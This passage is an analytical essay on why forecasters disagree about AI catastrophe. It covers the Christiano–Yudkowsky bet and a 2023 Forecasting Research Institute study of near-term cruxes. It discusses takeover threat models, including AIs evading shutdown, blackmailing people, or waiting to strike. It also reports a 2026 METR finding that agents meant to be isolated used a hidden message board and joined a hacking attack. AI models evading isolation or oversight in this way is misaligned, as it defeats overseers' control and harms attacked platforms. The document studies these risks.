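92% / 84% = 1.1

Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as him if there was a gold medal, and him 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was not. When a reader objected that neither man had studied the question carefully, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less.

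AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Even by the original rule, the result shouldn't change anyone's opinion drastically. Someone who thought Christiano four times as likely as Yudkowsky to be right about AI in general would now think him twice as likely, so their confidence in him would fall from 80% to 67%.

The result showed that Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it was much weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky had got his figure by doubling someone else's forecast, not from his theory of intelligence. One reader who worked in deep learning took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons and thought most people in the field would too. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal could come well before AI transformed the economy. AI systems had reached the silver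 standard in 2024, which looks more like steady improvement than a sudden jump.

Christiano had also given a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He thought this was a better test, since winning gold can depend on the problems being easy that year. The systems that reached the gold standard in 2025 solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest under his rule. Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for this, so the result doesn't count against him.

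Christiano also made a prediction, still unresolved, that was closer to their real disagreement. He gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045.

### Christiano's list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument.

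Six of the agreements are about how badly society is likely to respond, five about how dangerous and fast-moving powerful AI will be, five about the weaknesses of alignment research and three about how training can go wrong. Christiano accepts that AIs could seize power in an abrupt coup, and that the world could become unrecognisable within years or even months of AI's first large effects. Hanson would probably reject several of these claims. The list therefore shows what divides two people who are both worried about AI, and the gap between the wider camps may have other causes.

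The table groups the disagreements by subject. The last column is a rough judgment of how many of them Christiano would have to reconsider if he accepted Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence, in which a general ability to pursue goals appears fairly suddenly and brings most other abilities with it.

| Subject | Disagreements | Dependent on the theory of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether progress is gradual, and what people can learn from weaker AIs | 9 | 9 |
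| How AIs generalise and how closely they resemble humans | 4 | 4 |
| Whether people can check AIs' work or use AIs to check one another | 4 | 2 |
| Pivotal acts and plans for survival | 3 | 1 |
| How research works and how hard alignment is | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **16** |

The entries on gradual progress are the clearest case. Christiano thinks that AIs will help with alignment research before they become dangerous, that their ability to improve themselves will grow gradually, and that researchers will be able to study deceptive AIs while they are still too weak to do much harm. None of this would be likely if the crucial abilities arrived together. Another reader might classify a few entries differently but would find it hard to get the total below ten.

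Other researchers' reactions also suggest that the entries are correlated. One had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and eleven of its points were also on Christiano's list. Another had reservations about only four of Christiano's 27 disagreements. If the 27 were independent and each equally likely to go either way, two people would agree on at least 23 of them about once in 6,400 times. But these researchers were responding to the same document and worked in the same small field, so a shared education could explain much of the overlap.

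The other eleven entries are harder to attribute to a theory of intelligence. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky gives up too quickly on whole lines of research when one version fails, knows little about current work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI systems), and underestimates how strongly governments would react to a company that tried to take over the world. Someone could agree with Christiano on all three points and still expect a sudden takeoff.

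Some of these entries may share a different cause, a disagreement about how confident to be. In five of the 27, Christiano calls Yudkowsky overconfident, and in four more he objects to how sure Yudkowsky is. Several of these are about AI itself. Christiano often says that a claim is plausible, or that nobody knows yet, where Yudkowsky treats it as nearly settled. This difference is close to the "meta-crux" that Soares noticed. In a comment on the list, Ngo wrote that if Yudkowsky understood his own ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he wouldn't have found them so hard to explain.

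Christiano also gives a reason to think that no single entry is decisive. He writes that most of them aren't part of his main hopes for alignment, and that there are many ways in which things might go well. Suppose there are five independent ways to succeed, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If Yudkowsky refuted one of Christiano's five hopes, the chance would fall only to 59%. But if all five depended on gradual progress, and Christiano became convinced that takeoff would be sudden, he would lose them all. The number of separate disagreements between them therefore depends on how many assumptions Christiano's hopes share. Judging by the table, they share many, but not all.

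Two broad disagreements, about how intelligence develops and how far to trust an abstract argument, explain the list better than 27 separate ones do. But gradual progress doesn't seem to be a crux for Yudkowsky in the way it is for Christiano. Commenting on *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky wrote "SO WHAT" and "EVERYONE STILL DIES" about a hypothetical in which AI doubled world output over four years before anyone built AGI.

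## How much of the gap near-term cruxes explained in a 2023 study

Christiano and Yudkowsky talked for weeks before they found one event to which they gave clearly different odds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, paid 22 people to search for such events more systematically. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

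The participants looked for near-term cruxes, meaning events that might or might not happen by 2030 and whose outcome would change people's estimates of the risk. For each event, the researchers calculated how much closer two opponents could expect their estimates to be once they knew the outcome, a measure that earlier debates lacked.

### Recruiting opponents and collecting questions

The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the tournament, and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found the first of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the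 size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

In April and May 2023 the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Few people persuaded anyone. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, partly because policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

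The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, on which each person spent about ten minutes, and four questions that were more careful and took about an hour each. Three of those four were reworked versions of quick questions. The fourth was about economic growth up to 2070, and all the other questions had a deadline of 2030.

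For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, since a person's overall estimate has to be the average of the probabilities of catastrophe with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

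The first measure, value of information (VOI), is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from finding out whether the event happened. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, then

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

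K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. K is zero if the news leaves a person's estimate where it was.

Someone might give catastrophe a 20% chance, and give a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If their estimate of catastrophe rises to 28% when this happens, it must fall to 15.7% when it doesn't. The formula gives this question a VOI of 0.0045. An infallible prediction of whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217 for the same person, so the question has about 2% of the maximum VOI.

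This percentage is more useful than the raw number for comparing the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The second change still has about nine times the raw VOI of the first, but as a share of the maximum, the first is 4.9% and the second is 0.8%.

The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the outcome. Their distance apart is K taken in both directions and added together. For two probabilities a and b, this simplifies to the gap between them multiplied by the gap in their log-odds:

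D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. In the study's terms, a question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, meaning the two should expect to agree more after the event, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, meaning they should expect to agree less.

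### The best shared question

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers calculated VOD for all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael.

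| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Distance D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22.2%. Their expected distance after 2030 is therefore

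0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466

This is 5.35% less than the present 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues convert the reduction to percentage points by taking 5.35% off the gap of 22.7, which leaves 21.48. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, so "about 5%" is right either way. In log-odds, the expected gap shrinks by only 1.7%.

If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected gap still shrinks because METR will probably not find them, and Yael would then be a little less worried.

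Nobody seems to have run the replacement test on the belief networks, but these figures are enough to run it for one pair and one claim. If Yael adopted Blake's view of how likely the finding is, Yael's estimate of the risk would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. If Blake adopted Yael's view, Blake's estimate would rise from 0.200% to 0.204%. So their disagreement about what METR will find explains almost none of the gap. They disagree much more about what the finding would mean. After such a finding, Yael would think a catastrophe about 140 times as likely as Blake would.

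If two people agree on how likely an event is, its VOD can't be positive, however strongly the event would change either person's estimate. This is because people can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, since if they did, they should already have changed it. A question can score well only if two people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Sabien similarly wanted opponents to accept the same if-then statements.

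### What each side wanted to know

The questions that mattered most to one group were mostly unimportant to the other. The table gives the median share of the maximum VOI.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
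| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar project finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, participants would probably take that as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than simply copy their colleagues.

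Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups' top questions otherwise didn't overlap, but this depends on how the questions are ranked. The METR question, which is the closest thing in the study to a double crux, ranks eighth for the skeptics by raw value of information (VOI) but second by share of the maximum.

The median person in both groups expected to learn nothing from six questions:

- whether AI would write at least five published review articles and five of the most popular apps
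- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year
- whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of AI models independently adopting goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals
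- whether one US party's voters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority
- whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems

The groups disagreed strongly about some of these questions. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing, and the median skeptic gave 10%. But neither thought the answer would affect the risk, so the question was not a crux for either of them.

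Some of the zeros may come from how the questions were worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs would seek resources and protect themselves, and the METR question on the same subject did well. One concerned participant said a published demonstration would be too easy to produce to mean much.

### Answers that would push the groups apart

For the median pair, 15 of the 37 questions would narrow the gap, 15 would widen it and seven would leave it about the same. Jern and colleagues had shown that evidence can move two careful people apart, and the participants in this study expected that to happen about as often as evidence would bring them closer.

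The most divisive question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Ngo and Soares, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant whose own estimate was 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%, which combine to about 5%. So the researchers probably won't report a halving, and Riley will become more worried. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap between Riley and Claire grows by 10.3%.

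Claire's estimate may have been a typing error, because the only skeptic whose initial forecast was that low later said it should have been one in a million. Using one in a million gives an increase of 10.8%, so the error would hardly matter. How the formula combines the two forecasts matters more. Using only Riley's 20%, the expected gap in percentage points does not change. The gap grows only because Claire's forecast makes the reassuring outcome seem less likely.

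Several other divisive questions follow the same pattern. An international pause, a solution to alignment or a set of new US policies would reassure the concerned group but hardly affect most skeptics. If one of these doesn't happen, only the concerned group changes its estimate of the risk.

### Why the result doesn't rule out a few cruxes

The disagreement could still come down to a few cruxes even if the best question closes only 5% of the gap.

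One limitation of the study is that its questions only cover events before 2030, less than eight years of a period that ends in 2100. Two people might disagree about the risk only because one expects AI to overtake humans in 2045 and the other in the distant future. That would be an excellent crux, but nothing that happens before 2030 would necessarily settle it. The study provides little evidence about cruxes that take longer to resolve, although its surveys of long-run expectations provide some.

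The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect the answer to any question to raise them. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%. One skeptic noticed this during the study. They had started at 0.000001%, but thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

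An event that would greatly change the skeptics' forecasts can therefore still have a low VOI if they think it unlikely. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. In log-odds, the gap between those medians would shrink by about 40%. The expected reduction is small because the median skeptic gives the finding a 1% chance. Using the concerned group's forecasts for the event instead makes the skeptics' median VOI about 120 times higher.

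Perhaps the most important gap in the study is that nobody gave forecasts for several events happening together. The METR finding, an AI that influences an election on its own initiative, and two escalating disasters caused by AI would each raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to between 1% and 1.3%. If they were independent evidence, all three together would raise it to more than 50%. They aren't independent, since an AI that could evade shutdown would also be better at interfering in elections, so the true figure would be lower. It could be anywhere between about 1% and 50%, and the study doesn't have the data to narrow that range. In the earlier calculation with five claims and one common cause, the five claims together changed the doubter's mind even though no single claim was enough.

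The results also varied a lot between pairs. The METR question, in its quick or careful version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the other 72 were spread over 21 different questions. The METR question made no difference for some pairs and would widen the gap for a few. Using each person's own best question, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. That is about twice the value of the best shared question for the concerned group and about eight times for the skeptics, which suggests that the most useful question differs from person to person even within a group. Some of the improvement is probably luck, though, because picking the highest of about three dozen noisy numbers inflates the result.

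### How much to trust the conditional forecasts

Participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a trivial case that only technically counts. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, although they might react the same way to any particular incident. This could explain part of the difference between Blake and Yael.

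Forecasts on the question about escalating disasters were unstable. The question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and then within three years an event about ten times as bad. On the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if this happened, above the group's usual estimate. On the one-hour version, with the same thresholds, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate, perhaps because people had thought more about how the world would respond. Even after an hour, one concerned participant put the risk at 90% if the disasters happened and another put it at 6%.

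People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would change their estimates only a little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. The data and code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package also show that participants sometimes gave different estimates of overall risk on different questions, which adds noise to any comparison between them.

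With eleven people in each group, small differences in rank mean little. The researchers resampled the participants many times to see which rankings were stable. In the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers ranked near the top in nearly every sample. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about 75% of the samples. The order of many of the other questions was mostly due to chance.

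These problems make 5% a poor estimate of how much cruxes could explain in principle. They do less to weaken the narrower conclusion that it is probably hard to name an event before 2030 that a typical pair could expect to bring them much closer. Twenty-two well-informed people looked for two months and didn't find one.

### What had happened by December 2026

Most of the questions have four years left to run, but one has almost certainly resolved yes, though a panel of experts still has to rule on it. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems, meaning that people had found key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to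 prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem.

Other questions are less clear because of their exact wording.

| Event by 2030 | Median concerned forecast | Median skeptic forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Almost certainly yes |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | The behaviour arguably fits, the response is unclear |
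| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | Arguable |
| METR or a similar project finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | Apparently not yet |

The second question lists behaviours that count as seeking power, including hacking without human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test, but had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The attack seems to count as hacking without human direction, although someone could object that the agents were already in a hacking test. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards, and ending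 a test might not count. The secret message board is some evidence of deception, but it doesn't show that a model can fool experts over a long period.

The METR question requires a conclusion about all the listed abilities. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR probably wouldn't have written that if it had already concluded that leading models could copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown in the wild.

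The question of whether AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the study's main result. Both groups thought such a proof unlikely, and the skeptics gave it a higher chance than the concerned group did. But their 2023 forecasts implied that it would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the median skeptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants took ten minutes to forecast their own reactions, so they may have been wrong. The institute could find out by asking them again.

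### Accuracy and the gap in risk estimates

Another way to settle the argument would be to see who forecasts better and trust that group's estimate of the risk. The 2022 tournament makes a first comparison possible, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters who had taken part in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, including the mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

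The four results are a reason to trust the experts more on the pace of AI progress. Multiplying the four probabilities suggests the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That overstates the evidence, because all four results came from the same general improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is about three.

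The experts' accuracy about AI is weak evidence that they are right about catastrophe. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated how fast green technology would improve, but experts did so by more. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may have been right about AI partly because they tended to expect technology to move quickly. The tournament's results had already shown that accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how much risk a person saw.

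The follow-up scored old forecasts but didn't ask people for new estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys come closer to doing that. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month, and the institute also surveys superforecasters. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel revisited a question from its first survey for the first time, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Repeating the question about catastrophe in the same way would show whether events are bringing the two sides together.

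Experts and superforecasters now disagree little about shorter-term dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

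It is less clear whether AI experts and superforecasters still disagree about catastrophe. In 2022, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. In 2026, the institute asked about the same kind of event, but its summary gives only the experts' medians, which were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Without the superforecasters' medians, the summary doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

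The 2026 figures suggest that the 2023 study might have found a stronger crux if its questions had combined several developments, as the rapid scenario does. The median expert put the risk at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. That difference is 1.7 in log-odds, almost as large as the gap of 1.8 between experts and superforecasters in 2022. Expectations about pace could explain nearly all of the 2022 gap if the experts had been certain of rapid progress, the superforecasters had been certain of slow progress, and both groups had accepted those two risk estimates. Real forecasters are less certain than that, and the two groups may disagree about how rapid progress would affect the risk.

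## Long-run expectations and general outlook in the same study

The near-term questions in the 2023 study left most of the disagreement unexplained. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants about the more distant future, and on some of these questions the two groups nearly agreed.

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. So the skeptics' low estimates of the risk don't come from doubts that AI will become very capable this century.

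The groups also gave similar odds that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm meant human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in well-being that would leave people in the typical country rating their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

### Why the gap shrinks

The thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm and a longer period than the study's main question. Two other questions help to separate the effects of these two differences. The last column shows how many times higher the concerned group's odds are.

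| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| AI does any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| AI does any of the severe harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The gap between the groups, measured in log-odds, falls from 5.34 in the first row to 0.44 in the last. About 70% of that fall comes from counting more kinds of harm, and the rest from allowing more time. In the second row, the groups are still far apart on whether AI will kill most of humanity, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

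The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the groups were thinking of different harms. If we add up the medians for each kind of harm by 2100, extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. More than half of the skeptics' total is the chance that people will deliberately use AI to make life miserable, for example by running a worldwide surveillance state. So two people who agree on a 30–40% chance of something terrible may still want to prevent quite different things.

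The groups also expected the harm at different times. The concerned group put nearly all of its risk before 2100, with only 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The skeptics put 12% and 20% in those later periods. Some skeptics saw 2100 as an arbitrary end date. Blake, the skeptic from the median pair on the METR question, suspected that people focus on 2100 because it is about one human lifetime away. On another forecasting platform, Blake had given human extinction by 2200 a 4% chance.

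The median concerned participant gave a 38% chance that powerful AI would be in use by 2100 and that life in the typical country would rate above 8 out of 10. The median skeptic gave this a 13.5% chance, and thought a rating between 4 and 8 was about twice as likely. So the concerned participants mostly expected AI to make the world much better or much worse, while the skeptics expected something more like the present. This is some evidence of a difference in outlook, because a general tendency to worry would also have lowered the concerned group's forecast of a very good future.

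### Four centuries between two dates

On questions of timing, the two groups disagreed most about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting powerful AI by 2100 but then another 350 years of human control. They said the last 5% of cognitive tasks might include many important ones, much as self-driving cars can handle most situations but took a long time to master the rest. They also thought that AI would need good robots to control physical resources, and that robots would improve more slowly. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, against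 4% in the concerned group.

If timing were a crux, the groups should come closer together once they assume the same pace of change. One question allows a rough check. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. But when they assumed that this growth would happen, their median forecasts of catastrophe were still 26% and 0.5%. In log-odds, that gap is only about a quarter smaller than it was without the assumption.

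Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Even within the concerned group, Vincent would raise the risk estimate to 60%, because growth that fast would show that AI had become very powerful, while Stella would lower it to 1%. The question only counted output from AI under human control, so Stella took a "yes" to show that people had learned to control it. This wording makes the question an imperfect test of timing, but a claim about speed can't resolve much of the disagreement if more than a third of the participants would become less worried on accepting it.

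### The four main arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement fell into four areas. One was how long AI would take to surpass humans in every relevant way. The concerned group thought AI would speed up its own development and wouldn't need robots because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone. Skeptics argued that few of the countless possible goals require this. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Gus, another skeptic, gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought some fellow skeptics would call that high. The concerned group replied that an AI might kill people without wanting them dead, by taking the land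 and energy they live on, as humans have done to other animals. Stella added that someone will eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that systems that are safe only because their abilities are limited won't be able to stop it.

The groups also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone. Claire, a skeptic, gave the example of Iqaluit in Arctic Canada, which has nearly 10,000 people and can only be reached by air or sea. Ike noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming. Pascal, from the concerned group, imagined that an AI might first spend years winning public support and reshaping the world, until few people lived out of its reach.

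The last area was how well society would respond. James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that would react to the first serious harm, so one bad incident wouldn't be enough to raise James's estimate. Riley, from the concerned group, answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that the world came close to nuclear war several times despite everyone's fear of it.

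### Whether these are cruxes

Four areas of disagreement would make a short list, but the study didn't ask for a probability on each, so nobody knows how much of the gap each one explains. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires all four to go the wrong way, and that the groups disagree equally about each. The concerned group would then give each about a 67% chance and the skeptics about 18.6%:

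0.67⁴ ≈ 20%

0.186⁴ ≈ 0.12%

A skeptic who came to agree with the concerned group about one of the four would go from 0.12% to 0.43%. Agreeing about a second would take them to 1.5%, and about a third to 5.6%. None of the four would be a crux for the skeptic on its own. But if the groups disagreed mostly about one of them, such as how often AI develops dangerous goals, that one would be an excellent crux. What participants wrote is consistent with both possibilities.

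The four also overlap. In one forum discussion, Pascal asked the skeptic Flint to imagine that an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint agreed that this would sway them, and Pascal said their own view would change if they became convinced that extermination would always be hard for an AI. This is very close to a double crux. But Pascal pointed out that the answer depends on how much power AI will have. If AI made the economy grow by 15% a year for thirty years, Pascal thought extermination would probably still take more than 0.1% of the AI's resources. If growth was 30% a year for longer than that, it would probably take less. The first economy would end up about 66 times its present size and the second more than 2,600 times, so the answer about extermination depended on the pace of AI progress.

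Kim, a skeptic, argued instead that a very powerful AI could exterminate humanity but would have little reason to, because humans would be no threat to it. A weaker AI would have more reason to try but would be more likely to fail. If Kim is right, people who concede that AI could become very powerful should worry less about its motives, and the concerned group's four probabilities can't all be high at once. Pascal had argued earlier in the discussion that an AI able to kill most people would be smart enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone.

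### Which outcome needs many things to happen

Three skeptics named the same main disagreement with the other group. They thought extinction would require a long chain of events and that such chains rarely occur in full. People would have to build a superintelligent AI, and it would have to turn hostile or careless, escape control and find a way to reach everybody. Teshi, a concerned participant, called this "default-success" reasoning, because humanity survives if any link fails. Teshi and others instead used "default-failure" reasoning, in which humanity survives only if people solve several hard problems, such as making AI share human aims, persuading every developer to use the solution and preventing a race between countries.

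The choice between the two can matter more than any of the individual probabilities. Suppose someone has no idea about any single step, and so gives each a 50% chance. If five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, the chance of extinction is

0.5⁵ = 3%

If five things must all go right for humanity to survive, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

Both calculations are correct, and neither person needs to know anything about AI to get an extreme answer. Simply dividing the story into more steps can also make either answer more extreme, unless the person raises the probability of each step to compensate.

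The real structure could be a mixture, with many routes to extinction that each take many steps. If there are ten independent routes of five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of happening, the chance that humanity reaches the end of at least one route is 27%. If the ten routes share their first four steps, the chance is only 6%. A skeptic and a concerned participant could therefore make progress by asking how many separate routes there are and which steps they share. Those questions are hard to answer, but they are more useful than asking which outcome is the default.

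Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, reached this disagreement on a video call. Wesley compared humanity to a driver with a stuck accelerator who is still steering as the car speeds up, and didn't find it very reassuring that the driver hasn't crashed yet. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but objected that Wesley was predicting one between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake also thought the world is so complex that events seldom follow anyone's theory. Wesley asked why complexity should save people, since it makes good outcomes as unpredictable as bad ones, and "very few of them leave humans alive".

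Wesley was right that ignorance alone doesn't favour survival. Anyone who says that the future will surprise us but humanity will probably be fine must be relying on something else, most likely the fact that humans have survived every surprise so far. But Blake's question about dates was also fair, because even if AI will eventually destroy humanity, that doesn't show it will happen before 2100. Wesley thought this difference in starting points explained most of the gap between their forecasts, and doubted that any forecasting question could resolve it.

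### Theory, precedent and extraordinary claims

Both groups accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will keep living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

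Skeptics were generally suspicious of theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake said "reality usually overwhelms theory", and mentioned the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to distrust them, and doubted that the groups could ever settle this. Concerned participants were more willing to accept the conclusions of such arguments, because they thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide.

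Both groups drew on theory and precedent. The concerned group often argued from the precedent that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study after learning more about how often this had happened. The skeptics had a theory that complex systems change slowly and resist threats. Much of the dispute is about which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and a preference for base rates doesn't help with that choice.

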